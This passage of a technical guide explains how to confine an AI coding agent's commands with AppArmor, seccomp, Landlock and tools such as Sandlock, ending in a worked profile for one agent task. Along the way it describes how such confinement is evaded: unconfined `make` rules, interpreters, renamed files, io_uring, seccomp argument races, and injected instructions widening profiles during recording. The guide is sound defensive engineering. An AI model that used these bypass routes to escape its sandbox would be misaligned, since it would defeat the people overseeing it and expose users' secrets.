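One rule can undo all of this. Suppose `make` keeps failing under `tools`, and the developer adds a shortcut:

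```
/usr/bin/make    Ux,    # defeats the profile
```

The agent can edit the project's Makefile, and `make` runs the commands it finds there. Those commands now run with all the developer's rights, so they can read SSH keys and start any program. The rest of the profile still restricts everything the agent does without `make`, but an attacker who controls the agent's commands can use `make` to get around those restrictions.

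The AppArmor manual describes a profile with `ux` rules as providing "negligible security", and reserves `Ux` for programs that absolutely must run unconfined. A program with one fixed function, such as restarting the machine, might qualify, but build tools, shells and interpreters do not, because they run whatever instructions they receive.

The fallback modes can have the same effect less visibly. A `PUx` rule confines a program only while its own profile is loaded. AppArmor's quick reference often recommends `PUx` over `Ux`, because a profile added later takes effect automatically. For an agent, `Px` is safer still, because a missing profile causes an error instead of letting the program run unconfined.

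The kernel flag `no_new_privs` offers some protection against such mistakes. Once a process sets it, AppArmor blocks any change of profile unless it can verify that the new profile is at least as strict as the current one. The flag would block the `make` rule above. It would also block the switch to `tools` in the example, because `tools` permits programs that its parent doesn't.

### Protecting a file instead of listing commands

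A denylist has to name every program that can read a secrets file, and most of those that Chen and Lin studied missed some. An AppArmor rule can name the file instead:

```
/home/dana/shop/**               rw,      # the project
audit deny /home/dana/**/.env    mrwkl,   # no .env file in any folder below home
```

The second line applies to every program run under the profile, whatever options it is given, including programs the developer installs later or the agent writes itself.

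Ubuntu uses the same method for tcpdump, a program that records network traffic. In the profile on the Ubuntu Wiki, tcpdump may read and write throughout the user's home folder, but deny rules block access to hidden files and the folder for the user's own programs. Hidden files include SSH keys and the scripts that run when the user opens a shell, so these rules protect secrets and future shell sessions.

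The rule can also block legitimate work. Many projects load passwords from `.env` when their tests run, and those tests would fail under this profile. The developer could give the test runner its own child profile with permission to read the file, but any code in the tests could then read it too, and the agent can usually edit the tests. Where the project allows it, a better solution is to keep worthless test passwords in a separate file whose name the rule doesn't cover.

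A file rule also protects only the file, not copies of its contents. If the developer's shell has already loaded the passwords into environment variables, the agent's commands may inherit them without opening the file. The harness has to remove such variables before it starts a command.

### Arguments and interpreters

AppArmor does not check a command's arguments, so permission to run a program covers all its options, as it usually does in a harness's allowlist. File and network rules limit what the program can do. But if the agent may write to the whole project, AppArmor allows both a command that cleans up one folder and a command that deletes everything in the project.

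The gap is widest with interpreters, programs such as Python that run instructions from a script. When an agent runs `python3 report.py`, the kernel checks that the profile permits executing Python and reading `report.py`, but it treats the script as ordinary data. The interpreter can also take instructions from the command line or another program's output, so there may be no script file to check.

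Permitting Python permits any program that someone can write in Python, within the file and network rules. The same applies to shells and Node, and to build tools and test runners, which execute code from the project. Python can do most of the file operations of the programs that an allowlist leaves out. If the list contains only `cat`, `git` and `python3`, the agent can't run `rm`, but it can delete files with a few lines of Python.

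Python would still have to start other programs through the kernel, so the execution rules still apply to them. It also can't open a forbidden file or make a forbidden connection. But allowing Python makes the allowlist a weaker limit on behaviour. A coding agent is of little use if it can't run the project's language or tests, so the file and network rules usually have to provide most of the protection for these agents.

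AppArmor's execution rules can exclude more programs when an agent has a narrower job. An agent that only searches documents and reports what it finds may need just a few search programs and no interpreter, provided the harness starts them directly and not through a shell.

Some Linux systems also combine many commands in one program file. BusyBox, common in small containers, provides hundreds of commands this way and usually gives each a link with a familiar name. AppArmor follows the link before it checks the path, so a rule that permits one of these commands permits them all.

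### Names, links and open files

AppArmor identifies files by path, so how it treats a file with several names depends on the type of link.

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. According to *Apparmor Link rules* (Johansen, 2021), AppArmor checks access after following the link, so that attackers can't use links to get around a rule. If a link called `harmless.txt` points to a forbidden `.env` file, AppArmor checks access to `.env`.

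A hard link is a second, equally valid name for the same file, so there is no original path to follow. AppArmor instead checks permissions when the link is created. The process needs link permission, and the new name can't grant more access than the existing one. If the profile doesn't let a process read a file under its existing name, the process can't create a readable name for it.

AppArmor's rules match file paths, so renaming or copying a file can change whether a process can read its contents. Gruenbacher and Arnold give the example of a process that may read /etc/shadow, which holds the system's password hashes. If an administrator renames that file to /etc/shadow.old and puts a new one in its place, the process can read the new file but not the old one. The same behaviour could expose a secret if an unconfined backup program copies `.env` to `env-backup.txt` inside the project. The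 agent can read the copy because the deny rule covers only the name `.env`.

AppArmor checks a file's path at the time of access, so an agent that is allowed to rename a folder above a file can get around a deny rule for that file's exact path. The pattern `/home/dana/**/.env` is safer because it matches `.env` in any folder below the home directory. An agent's profile also shouldn't allow mounting file systems, since a mount could make existing files appear under new paths.

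A process can also pass an open file to another process. In Gruenbacher and Arnold's design, AppArmor checks the file again under the recipient's profile unless it came from an unconfined process. This exemption lets confined programs use the terminal without a rule for every possible input and output. It also lets an unconfined harness give a command access, perhaps by accident, to a file that the command's profile forbids.

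### The shared kernel

AppArmor runs in the kernel, which the agent shares with every other program, so a serious kernel flaw may let an attacker control the code that enforces the profile. AppArmor's own code can also have flaws. Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) describes nine vulnerabilities, since patched, that could in some circumstances let a local user remove protections or become root.

AppArmor can somewhat reduce the kernel's exposure to attack by restricting user namespaces. These let an ordinary process act as root inside its own environment, which gives it access to kernel code it couldn't otherwise reach. According to the AppArmor manual, user namespaces have been part of several attacks on the kernel, and a profile can forbid a program from creating them. But some sandboxes need them, so a developer who combines one with AppArmor may have to allow user namespaces for the program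 that sets up the sandbox.

### SELinux and Landlock

SELinux, the standard choice on Fedora and Red Hat systems, also enforces mandatory access control, but it uses labels instead of paths. The system stores a label with each file, assigns one to each process, and uses rules about those labels to decide what a process may do. A secrets file keeps its label when renamed, so labels suit policies about who may see particular data. Paths are more convenient when the name itself matters. Login programs, for example, trust whatever file is at /etc/passwd, and an AppArmor rule still protects that path after an administrator replaces the file. Labels need maintenance because a file with the wrong label gets the wrong protection, and a copy may receive a different label from the original. SELinux doesn't solve the interpreter problem either, because it can check Python's access to a file but not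 the script's purpose. For most developers, the choice depends on which system their Linux distribution already uses.

In the Linux kernel documentation page *Landlock*, Salaün (2026) describes Landlock as a way for any process, including an unprivileged one, to restrict itself in addition to any system-wide rules. It needs no administrator, so it is easier to ship with an agent than an AppArmor profile, which someone has to install as root. A harness can start a new process, restrict it to the project folder and then run the model's command in it, with different limits for each task. The example in the documentation covers files, TCP and UDP connections, some Unix sockets, signals, namespaces and capabilities. Older kernels support fewer of these, and the documentation recommends that programs apply whatever restrictions are available, so the same agent may have weaker limits on an older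 kernel. Landlock also relies on the harness to choose the rules and apply them before the command starts. If the harness has a bug or takes its settings from a file the agent can edit, the limits may be too loose, whereas an AppArmor profile that an administrator has attached applies regardless of what the harness does.

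## How does seccomp limit system calls, and why can it not tell commands apart?

AppArmor and Landlock base their decisions on files, addresses and other objects that the kernel manages. seccomp (secure computing) acts earlier, when a program makes a system call, and decides from the call's number and a few raw argument values. An ordinary process can load a seccomp filter without an administrator's help. The filter can block entire system calls for an agent, but it can't allow `git` while refusing another program.

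According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, a process in strict mode, the original version of seccomp, can only read and write files it has already opened, exit, and return from a signal handler. The kernel kills it if it tries anything else. This suits a program that does calculations on untrusted input, but the kernel would kill `cat README.md` before it opened the file. Seccomp filters let a developer choose which system calls to permit instead of using this fixed set.

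### How a filter reaches a verdict

A seccomp filter is a small program of at most 4,096 instructions, written in a simple language called BPF that was first designed for selecting network packets. The kernel runs it on every system call the process makes, before doing any of the requested work. The filter receives four things:

- the number of the system call
- the processor architecture whose calling convention the program used
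- the instruction pointer, which is the address of the instruction that made the call
- up to six arguments, as raw 64-bit numbers

A typical filter works in this order:

1. It loads the architecture and ends the process if it isn't the expected one.
2. It loads the call number and compares it with the numbers in its rules.
3. For some calls, it also compares one or more arguments with fixed values.
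4. It returns a verdict, and the kernel carries that out.

The filter must check the architecture first because system call numbers differ between architectures, and one processor can support several calling conventions. On an ordinary 64-bit PC, a program can also make calls in the older 32-bit style, where the same number may mean a different call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes a missing architecture check as the biggest pitfall in writing filters.

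These are the possible verdicts, from highest precedence to lowest:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process |
| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | Skips the call and sends the program a signal |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number chosen by the filter |
| User notification | Pauses the call and asks a supervising process |
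| Trace | Hands the call to a debugger-like process, if one is attached |
| Log | Records the call and runs it |
| Allow | Runs the call |

Returning an error is usually the best way to refuse an agent's system call, because the command can print "Operation not permitted", the harness adds that to the prompt, and the model can try something else. If the kernel kills the process, the model may get no explanation. The log verdict, much like AppArmor's complain mode, helps a developer find out which calls a program needs.

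A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them on each call and applies the result with the highest precedence, so a new filter can block more calls but can't allow one that an older filter blocks. Child processes inherit the filters, and the filters stay in place when a process loads a new program. A filter that the harness applies to the shell therefore also covers git, the test runner and any program the tests start.

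A filter is also stateless, as *SysComb* (2026) notes, so its decision on each call can't depend on earlier calls. For example, it can't allow network access at first and then block it once the process has read a secret.

### Why the filter can't recognise a program

When a shell starts a program, it normally uses the system call `execve`. The call has three arguments: the path of the program file, the list of command arguments and the environment variables. All three are too large to fit in a 64-bit number, so the shell stores them in its memory and passes their addresses, which programmers call pointers. A filter on an ordinary 64-bit PC would receive something like this, with invented addresses:

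| Data | `cat README.md` | `git push` |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | 59 (`execve`) | 59 (`execve`) |
| Architecture | x86-64 | x86-64 |
| Program path | 0x55d0c8a41f30 | 0x55d0c8a42a10 |
| Command arguments | 0x55d0c8a43080 | 0x55d0c8a43140 |
| Environment | 0x55d0c8a3e000 | 0x55d0c8a3e000 |

The path `/usr/bin/cat` is at the first address, but BPF filters can't follow pointers to read it. The address doesn't identify the program, because it depends on where the shell stored the text, and the shell may reuse the same address for the next command. A filter can refuse or allow call 59, but the choice applies to every program.

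Seccomp filters can't read a process's memory, a deliberate restriction that prevents a race between check and use. Suppose a filter could read memory, and a process with two threads (parts that run at the same time and share memory) asked to start `/usr/bin/cat`. The filter would read the path and approve it. Before the kernel read the path to find the file, the second thread could replace it with the path of another program, and the kernel would start that program instead. According to the kernel documentation, this kind of race is common in systems that intercept system calls.

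Kernel developers have looked for a way around the restriction. *Seccomp and deep argument inspection* (Edge, 2020) describes a plan by Kees Cook, who develops seccomp, to have the kernel copy some arguments before the filter runs. The filter and the system call would then use the same copy, so changing the original would have no effect. The plan covered newer calls such as `openat2`, which opens files and takes its options in a block of memory. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, refused to have seccomp follow further pointers inside such blocks.

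Cook's 2020 slides, *seccomp feature development*, record an agreement that checking file paths is out of scope, because a path isn't a stable way to refer to a file and security modules such as AppArmor are better suited to such checks.

A seccomp filter can still forbid starting any program, but this is awkward to use. The sample program in the Linux manual loads a filter that refuses `execve` and then tries to run `whoami`, which the kernel refuses to start. A harness can't load such a filter and then launch a command, because the launch is itself an `execve` call. The launched program has to load the filter once it is running.

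Blocking the system calls that start programs can work for a component with a fixed job. If a Python process summarises documents and never needs another program, its developer can have it install a seccomp filter that blocks `execve` and `execveat` before it opens any untrusted text. The process could still delete or send files with its own Python code, so it would need other restrictions too. The filter would be no use for a shell, because a shell's main purpose is to start programs.

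The same limit applies to files and network addresses. `openat`, the usual call for opening a file, takes a pointer to the path, so a filter can't tell `README.md` from `.env`. `connect` takes a pointer to the destination address, so a filter can't tell a local proxy from an attacker's server.

### Removing kernel functions an agent never needs

The kernel documentation describes system call filtering as a tool that sandbox developers can use to reduce the kernel code a program can reach, but says that it "isn't a sandbox." Linux offers every process a large number of system calls, and many programs never use most of them. Each call runs kernel code that may contain a flaw. AppArmor can't protect a machine from an attacker who has taken over the kernel, so blocking unnecessary calls also makes the AppArmor profile more dependable.

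Developers rarely write BPF instructions by hand. The following fragment uses libseccomp, a library that generates them:

```c
/* Run any call that no rule below refuses. */
scmp_filter_ctx f = seccomp_init(SCMP_ACT_ALLOW);

/* Refuse three kernel functions, whatever their arguments. */
seccomp_rule_add(f, SCMP_ACT_ERRNO(EPERM), SCMP_SYS(bpf), 0);            /* load code into the kernel */
seccomp_rule_add(f, SCMP_ACT_ERRNO(EPERM), SCMP_SYS(ptrace), 0);         /* inspect and alter other processes */
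seccomp_rule_add(f, SCMP_ACT_ERRNO(EPERM), SCMP_SYS(io_uring_setup), 0); /* queue work past the filter */

/* Refuse every new socket except Unix sockets, which stay on this machine.
   Argument 0 of socket() is the address family, a plain number. */
seccomp_rule_add(f, SCMP_ACT_ERRNO(EPERM), SCMP_SYS(socket), 1,
                 SCMP_A0(SCMP_CMP_NE, AF_UNIX));

seccomp_load(f);   /* from here on, the process can't remove the filter */
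```

The socket rule works because a program must create a socket before it connects anywhere, and it passes the kind of socket as a number. A command under this filter can't open an internet connection, but it can still use one that was already open when it started, so the harness has to close those first. The command can also contact the Docker service or an SSH key helper through a Unix socket, unless an AppArmor rule blocks the socket's path.

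The rule above refuses everything other than Unix sockets, partly because the kernel uses only the lower 32 bits of this argument while the filter compares all 64. If the rule instead listed forbidden kinds of socket, a program could set bits in the unused half so that a forbidden value no longer matched the list. The rule above refuses any value with those extra bits.

`io_uring` is a kernel feature that speeds up file and network operations. A program places requests in memory it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out without a separate system call for each one. Edge reports that the developer Jann Horn warned in 2020 that programs could use it to perform operations a filter was meant to prevent. The filter can't read the requests in shared memory, so the simplest protection is to block `io_uring` entirely. Programs that rely on it then have to use ordinary system calls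 or fail.

Apart from the socket rule, the example is a denylist. The Linux manual strongly recommends an allowlist, because someone has to update a denylist whenever Linux adds a dangerous call. For instance, Linux 5.2 added a second set of calls for mounting file systems, and a filter that refuses only `mount` doesn't block them.

An allowlist suits a program whose behaviour is known in advance, but a coding agent runs compilers, package managers and whatever else the project uses. The system calls these programs make can also change, because they usually make them through the C library. From version 2.26, the library's function for opening a file uses `openat` instead of `open`, so an allowlist that contained only `open` would have stopped working after that update. Testing may also miss a call that a program needs only rarely. For a general agent, a denylist of calls it clearly doesn't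 need is easier to maintain, if AppArmor or Landlock controls the agent's file and network access.

### Asking a supervising process

Some decisions depend on data that a filter can't read. User notification lets the filter pass those calls to a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the restricted one. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the sequence:

1. The process loads a filter that marks certain calls for notification, and the supervisor receives a channel for the messages.
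2. When the process makes one of these calls, the kernel pauses it and sends the supervisor the call's number and arguments.
3. The supervisor can follow a pointer by reading the paused process's memory, for example to find the path of a program.
4. The supervisor returns an error, performs the operation itself and passes back the result, or tells the kernel to continue with the original call.

The supervisor cannot reliably enforce a command allowlist by reading each path and continuing only the permitted ones, because the "continue" response brings back the race. Another thread can change the path after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel reads it. The manual therefore states that user notification "can not be used to implement a security policy". It is meant for a more privileged process to do work on behalf of a less privileged one, such as mounting a disk for a container.

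Of the supervisor's three responses, only "continue" makes the kernel reread memory that the process controls. If the supervisor returns an error, the kernel never runs the call, so a later change to the memory has no effect. If the supervisor performs the operation itself, it uses its own copy of the arguments, which the process can't change. But it can't perform `execve` on another process's behalf, because the call replaces the program running inside the process that makes it. Starting a program is therefore the hardest case to check safely.

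### Sandlock's division of work

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox designed for AI agents. Landlock and a seccomp filter enforce every rule the developer can set before a command starts, and a supervisor handles decisions that can't be made in advance. The sandbox needs no root access, container image or administrator.

| Decision | Where Sandlock makes it |
|---|---|
| Which folders a command may read or write | Landlock |
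| Which TCP ports it may connect to, if the host doesn't matter | Landlock |
| Which system calls it may never make | seccomp filter |
| Which hosts it may contact | Supervisor, which makes the connection itself |
| Which web requests it may send | Local proxy, after the supervisor redirects the connection |
| What to do when it starts a program | Supervisor, through a function the developer writes |

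For a network connection, the supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy, and connects using it. It looks up permitted host names when the sandbox starts and keeps the resulting addresses, so an attacker can't later redirect an allowed name to another machine. The proxy can apply narrower limits, such as permitting only one kind of request to one URL. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the command trusts a certificate that lets the proxy read the traffic.

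Sandlock has to use the "continue" response for `execve`, so it pauses every thread and process that could alter the arguments while the supervisor reads them. It also tracks new processes from creation so that it can pause them too. If the system doesn't allow this, Sandlock does not start the program.

Sandlock can therefore read a command's arguments without a race, but Wang and Zheng describe this as "an observation and policy-tightening signal, not a containment boundary". Hostile code can rename a program or do that program's work itself, so reading the arguments reliably doesn't fix the weakness of harness allowlists.

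The signal is more useful for detecting when a task reaches a new stage. Installing packages with `npm install` needs the network, but the tests that follow may not. When the supervisor detects the test runner starting, it can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. This protection still depends on detecting the right moment, and an attacker's code might run during installation, while the network is available. The example in Sandlock's README also uses the arguments to block a download program by name, which the paper warns against. In the paper's version, the function only records the match.

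Sandlock adds little delay. Starting a trivial command took about 5 ms longer than without it, while Docker was roughly 44 times slower than Sandlock. A harness could therefore give each command its own sandbox without a noticeable delay, even though an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. Redis, a database often used in speed tests, ran as fast in the sandbox as outside it, within the variation between runs. Supervision raised the typical round trip for a network message from 20 to 55 microseconds, but that is negligible beside a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

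Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of file access, network access, and process and memory limits, and all ten gave the intended result. These tests show that the rules work in ordinary use, but not that they resist a determined attacker. Python, `make`, Node and pytest ran unmodified once the researchers allowed access to the programs' temporary folders, but Wang and Zheng left a broader study of compatibility for later. In their threat model, they assume that the kernel, the supervisor and the harness are trustworthy.

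By default, Sandlock won't start on a Linux kernel older than 6.12. Version 0.8.6 (2026) has settings that let it run on older kernels with weaker protection. Making someone choose the weaker protection is safer than weakening the sandbox silently. Newer kernels may also reduce the supervisor's work. The paper leaves UDP traffic to the supervisor because Landlock didn't cover it, but Salaün's current Landlock documentation includes rules for UDP.

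Wang has also proposed kernel changes that would close the race without freezing anything. Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 1/3] seccomp*, first suggested that the kernel copy the arguments and use its own copy when the call continued. The kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) objected to the extra code this would add to ordinary file lookups, calling it "not acceptable at all". In Wang's later design, the supervisor places a sealed copy in the process's memory, where the process can't change it, and the kernel resumes the call with its arguments pointing there. Wang posted the seventh version on July 24, 2026. A supervisor with this feature could safely approve one program path and refuse another, but it would still have to judge what the approved program might do.

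### Using seccomp with AppArmor

When a process has both an AppArmor profile and a seccomp filter, an operation must pass both. The filter runs first, as the call enters the kernel, and AppArmor checks the particular file or socket later.

| Operation | What a seccomp filter can distinguish | What AppArmor can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Start a program | Nothing: all programs or none | The program's path, and the profile it will run under |
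| Open a file | Sometimes reading from writing, but not the path | The path, and reading from writing |
| Create a socket | The kind of socket | The kind of socket |
| Connect to another machine | Nothing: all destinations or none | The address and port, on kernels that support this |
| Use a rarely needed kernel function | The call's number | Only functions for which AppArmor has a check |

A command allowlist therefore belongs in the AppArmor profile, and the seccomp filter can block kernel functions that AppArmor has no rule for. However, the `no_new_privs` flag can cause the two to interfere with each other.

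An ordinary process has to set the `no_new_privs` flag before it can load a filter. Some programs, such as `sudo`, start with root's privileges even when an ordinary user runs them, and they may give up those privileges by making a system call. A malicious filter could skip that call and report success, leaving the program running as root. With the flag set, starting a program can't give a process additional privileges, so this attack fails. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that child processes inherit the flag and that nothing can unset it. The flag also prevents an agent's commands from becoming root through `sudo`.

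The flag also blocks the switch from `coding-agent` to `tools` in the earlier AppArmor example. If the harness creates a process, sets the flag, loads a filter and then tries to start `bash`, the kernel does not start the shell.

Johansen (2025), in *Deny messages for systemd rule*, says the problem arises because the flag takes effect before the new program starts, while AppArmor changes profiles as the program starts. SELinux has a permission that overrides the restriction, but AppArmor didn't have one when Johansen wrote in November 2025.

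One solution is to change profiles before setting the flag. The harness can start a small launcher instead of `bash`:

```
# in the coding-agent profile
/usr/local/bin/agent-launch   Cx -> tools,   # change profile first

# in the tools profile
/usr/local/bin/agent-launch   rm,            # the launcher's own program file
/usr/bin/bash                 rmix,          # the shell stays under tools
```

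The launcher switches to the `tools` profile when it starts. It then sets the `no_new_privs` flag, loads the seccomp filter and starts `bash`, which keeps the same profile because of the `ix` rule. AppArmor doesn't block the launch because the profile doesn't change after the flag is set.

Johansen suggests another solution, called stacking, which keeps the current profile and adds a second one:

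```
/usr/bin/bash   Px -> &shell-tools,   # coding-agent and shell-tools both apply
```

Every operation then has to satisfy both profiles. AppArmor can allow this change under `no_new_privs` because adding a profile can't give the process more access. But `coding-agent` would have to permit `cat`, `git` and every other program the shell needs, so the harness would have a broader profile than before. The launcher keeps the two sets of rights separate, but it is one more program to maintain.

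Software that sets the flag automatically can cause the same conflict. Sandlock sets it before starting a command, so an AppArmor rule that changes the command's profile when it starts may fail. The kernel documentation warns that a service manager can cause a similar problem if it sets the flag before launching other programs.

AppArmor's behavior also depends on the kernel version. *Attempting FullSystemPolicy with Ubuntu 18.04.2 LTS* (Ian, 2019) quotes a 2019 message in which Johansen explained that Linux 4.13 to 4.16 only let a confined process add profiles to its stack. From 4.17, AppArmor compared the new profile with the restrictions in force when the process set the flag. A setup that works on one machine may therefore fail on one with an older kernel.

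A developer can check the result from inside a running command. `/proc/self/attr/current` contains the name of the active AppArmor profile, and `/proc/self/status` shows whether the process has a seccomp filter and the `no_new_privs` flag.

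## How is a profile written for a single task?

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a Python project and push the result to GitHub as a new branch. The agent has to read the code, run the test, edit a few files, commit the change and make one connection to GitHub. A profile for this task should permit those actions and as little else as possible.

The task has two phases. In the first, the agent fixes the test by running project code and commands that the model chooses. In the second, it pushes the change with one fixed command, the only step that needs network access.

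| | Fixing the test | Pushing the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | bash, cat, ls, grep, sed, git and Python | git and its helper for web connections |
| Readable files | The project, its installed packages, Python's library, Dana's git settings | The project's `.git` folder and web certificates |
| Writable files | Code and tests, git's commit data, one temporary folder | git's record of the remote branches |
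| Network | None | The project's repository on GitHub, through a local proxy |
| System calls | Ordinary calls for files, processes and memory; Unix sockets | The same, plus internet sockets |

The example assumes that the project's packages are already installed in `.venv`, a folder inside the project, and that the tests don't contact other machines.

### The AppArmor profile

The harness starts commands through two small launchers that an administrator has installed. `agent-launch` starts a shell for the model's commands. `agent-push` runs one fixed `git push`, with git's hooks turned off and a branch name that the harness chose at the start. Each launcher switches to its own profile as it starts, then sets the `no_new_privs` flag and loads a seccomp filter.

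```
abi <abi/4.0>,              # check that this covers address and port rules
include <tunables/global>   # standard variables

profile coding-agent /usr/bin/coding-agent {
    # The harness's own rules go here.
    /usr/local/bin/agent-launch  Cx -> fix,    # every command the model proposes
    /usr/local/bin/agent-push    Cx -> push,   # only the harness can start a push
    signal (send) peer=coding-agent//*,        # stop a command that hangs

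    profile fix {
        include <abstractions/base>            # C library, /dev/null and similar
        signal (receive) peer=coding-agent,    # accept the harness's stop signal

        /usr/local/bin/agent-launch      rm,     # the launcher's own file
        /usr/bin/{bash,cat,ls,grep,sed}  rmix,   # explore and edit the code
        /usr/bin/git                     rmix,   # read the history and commit
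        /usr/lib/git-core/**             rmix,   # smaller programs that git starts
        /usr/bin/python3*                rmix,   # run the tests
        /usr/lib/python3*/**             rm,     # Python's standard library

        /home/dana/shop/                 r,      # list the project folder
        /home/dana/shop/[^.]**           rwk,    # code and tests
        /home/dana/shop/.gitignore       r,      # files that git should skip
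        /home/dana/shop/.venv/**         rm,     # installed packages
        deny /home/dana/shop/.venv/**    w,      # no changes to them, and no log entries
        audit deny /home/dana/**/.env    mrwkl,  # passwords, in any subfolder

        /home/dana/shop/.git/{,**}       r,      # the project's history
        /home/dana/shop/.git/{HEAD,index,COMMIT_EDITMSG}{,.lock}  rw,   # commit
        /home/dana/shop/.git/{objects,refs/heads,logs}/**         rwl,  # commit
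        /home/dana/.gitconfig            r,      # Dana's name for the commit
        owner /tmp/agent-shop/{,**}      rwk,    # temporary files
    }

    profile push {
        include <abstractions/base>            # as above
        include <abstractions/ssl_certs>       # check the server's certificate
        signal (receive) peer=coding-agent,    # as above

        /usr/local/bin/agent-push             rm,     # the launcher's own file
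        /usr/bin/git                          rmix,   # send the branch
        /usr/lib/git-core/git{,-remote-http}  rmix,   # make the web connection
        /home/dana/shop/.git/{,**}            r,      # the commits to send
        /home/dana/shop/.git/{refs,logs/refs}/remotes/**  rw,  # record the result

        # create a socket, but connect only to the local proxy
        network (create, getattr, getopt, setopt, shutdown) inet stream,
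        network (connect, send, receive) inet stream peer=(ip=127.0.0.1 port=3128),
    }
}
```

The pattern `[^.]**` matches anything in the project folder whose name doesn't begin with a dot. It leaves out `.git/config` and `.git/hooks`, which can make git start other programs, and `.github`, which can contain scripts that GitHub runs after a push. If the agent could write to these, it could cause code to run outside the profile.

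The `fix` profile has to permit Python, so most of its protection comes from the file rules and the lack of a network rule. The `push` profile permits no shell and no Python, so its list of programs is a much stronger limit than the list in `fix`.

The proxy on port 3128 forwards requests only to this repository's address. It also adds Dana's GitHub token to them, so no process under either child profile holds the token. To do this with encrypted traffic, the proxy needs a certificate that git trusts.

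File locations differ between Linux distributions, so Dana should try the profile on a harmless task in complain mode before enforcing it.

### The seccomp policy

Both filters allow everything except the following calls, which return an error:

| Refused calls | Phase | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `socket`, except for Unix sockets | Fix | The tests need no network |
| `io_uring_setup` | Both | It can queue file and network operations that the filter doesn't see |
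| `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev` | Both | They can read or alter other processes |
| `mount`, `move_mount`, `open_tree`, `fsopen`, `pivot_root` | Both | They can make files appear under new paths, which would undermine AppArmor's path rules |
| `unshare`, `setns` | Both | They create or enter namespaces, which expose more kernel code |
| `keyctl`, `add_key`, `request_key` | Both | They reach the kernel's own store of keys, which may hold credentials from Dana's login |
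| `bpf`, `perf_event_open`, `init_module`, `finit_module`, `kexec_load` | Both | They serve system administration and have no part in the task |

The socket rule repeats a limit that AppArmor already sets, because the `fix` profile has no network rule. The repetition is useful if someone later adds one by mistake. During the push, only AppArmor restricts the destination, because the filter can't read it.

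### Learning rules from a log

Writing such a profile by hand requires knowing details like which files git changes when it commits. AppArmor's tools can collect these details from a run. According to AppArmor's *aa-genprof* (2024), the cycle works as follows:

1. The tool creates a basic profile in complain mode and places a marker in the system log.
2. The user runs the program and tries all its functions.
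3. The tool reads the log from the marker onwards and asks the user about each access that no rule covers.
4. The user repeats the second and third steps until no new accesses appear, and the tool then switches the profile to enforce mode.

Ubuntu recommends designing a test plan first, with small cases such as starting and stopping the program. For a coding agent, the project's build and test commands are good first cases because they are much more predictable than the commands a model generates.

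A log entry from Dana's trial run might look like this, without its timestamp and process numbers:

```
apparmor="ALLOWED" operation="open" profile="coding-agent//fix"
  name="/home/dana/.config/git/ignore" comm="git" requested_mask="r"
```

Git, running under `fix`, opened Dana's personal list of files to ignore. "ALLOWED" means that complain mode let the access through although no rule permitted it. The correct response is a rule for this one file, but the tool makes broader rules just as easy. In AppArmor's *aa-logprof*, the program that asks the questions, the G key replaces the end of the path with a wildcard:

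| Presses of G | Resulting rule covers | What else becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `/home/dana/.config/git/ignore` | Nothing |
| 1 | `/home/dana/.config/git/*` | A file in which git can store passwords |
| 2 | `/home/dana/.config/**` | Other programs' settings, often with login tokens |
| 3 | `/home/dana/**` | Almost everything Dana owns |

If `aa-logprof` has wildcard patterns to suggest, it preselects the shortest, which is often the broadest. Its default answer is Allow for accesses recorded in complain mode. It also deletes existing rules that a new rule covers, so a later reader of the profile can't see that a narrower rule used to be enough.

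The tool is stricter about starting programs. It never preselects unconfined execution, and AppArmor's *logprof.conf* limits the choices for some common programs. `grep` and `sed`, for example, can only inherit the caller's profile. But for bash, the file offers a choice between inheriting and running unconfined, with a warning that things will probably break if bash has its own profile. In Dana's profile, the launcher switches profile before bash starts, so bash can inherit its caller's profile.

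If an agent reads a malicious web page while its profile is being recorded in complain mode, the kernel allows any access the injected instructions lead it to attempt and logs it alongside the legitimate ones. The tool then suggests allowing that access permanently. The recording should therefore use a disposable copy of the project, text that Dana trusts and no real credentials.

Even a clean recording covers only what happened during it. When enough loose files have built up, Git tidies its storage after a commit, writing to files that an ordinary commit doesn't touch. A short trial would probably miss this. Under the profile above, commits would succeed, but the tidying could fail weeks later.

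*KubeGuard* (2025) uses a language model to turn logs from Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, into configurations with fewer privileges. This saves work, but the logs still lack the rare steps.

### Recording people instead of agents

Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026), in *TClone*, present a system that lets agents operate ordinary desktop applications in copies of a user's workspace. They record the system calls, files and devices that each application uses while a person operates it, and the recording becomes the allowlist for agents using the same application. The system enforces the allowlist with seccomp and SELinux. An injected instruction can't influence these profiles, because no agent takes part in making them.

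In the study, a process on an ordinary machine had access to more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The people and agents studied used roughly a quarter of those system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

However, Huang and colleagues note that agents use Python scripts and xdotool (a program that simulates mouse and keyboard input), which people don't use directly. They recommend separate policies for package management and system configuration because these tasks need irregular and sometimes privileged access. Their experiments measure speed and memory use, so it remains unclear how often the profiles cause false denials or stop an attack.

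For Dana's task, a recording of a person fixing a test would probably capture Python and git well, but it might include an editor the agent never opens and leave out `sed`, which many agents use to edit files. More seriously, one person may use the same application for many tasks, and a profile that covers all of them permits more than any single task requires.

### Deriving permissions from the request

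A narrower profile can start from the user's request. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a language model receives only the system prompt and the user's task, and writes lists of permitted network domains, file paths and shell commands. It is instructed to leave out anything the task doesn't require and to refer doubtful cases to the user.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how accurately a model can make such choices. It covers credentials and tool permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, but doesn't generate AppArmor or seccomp rules.

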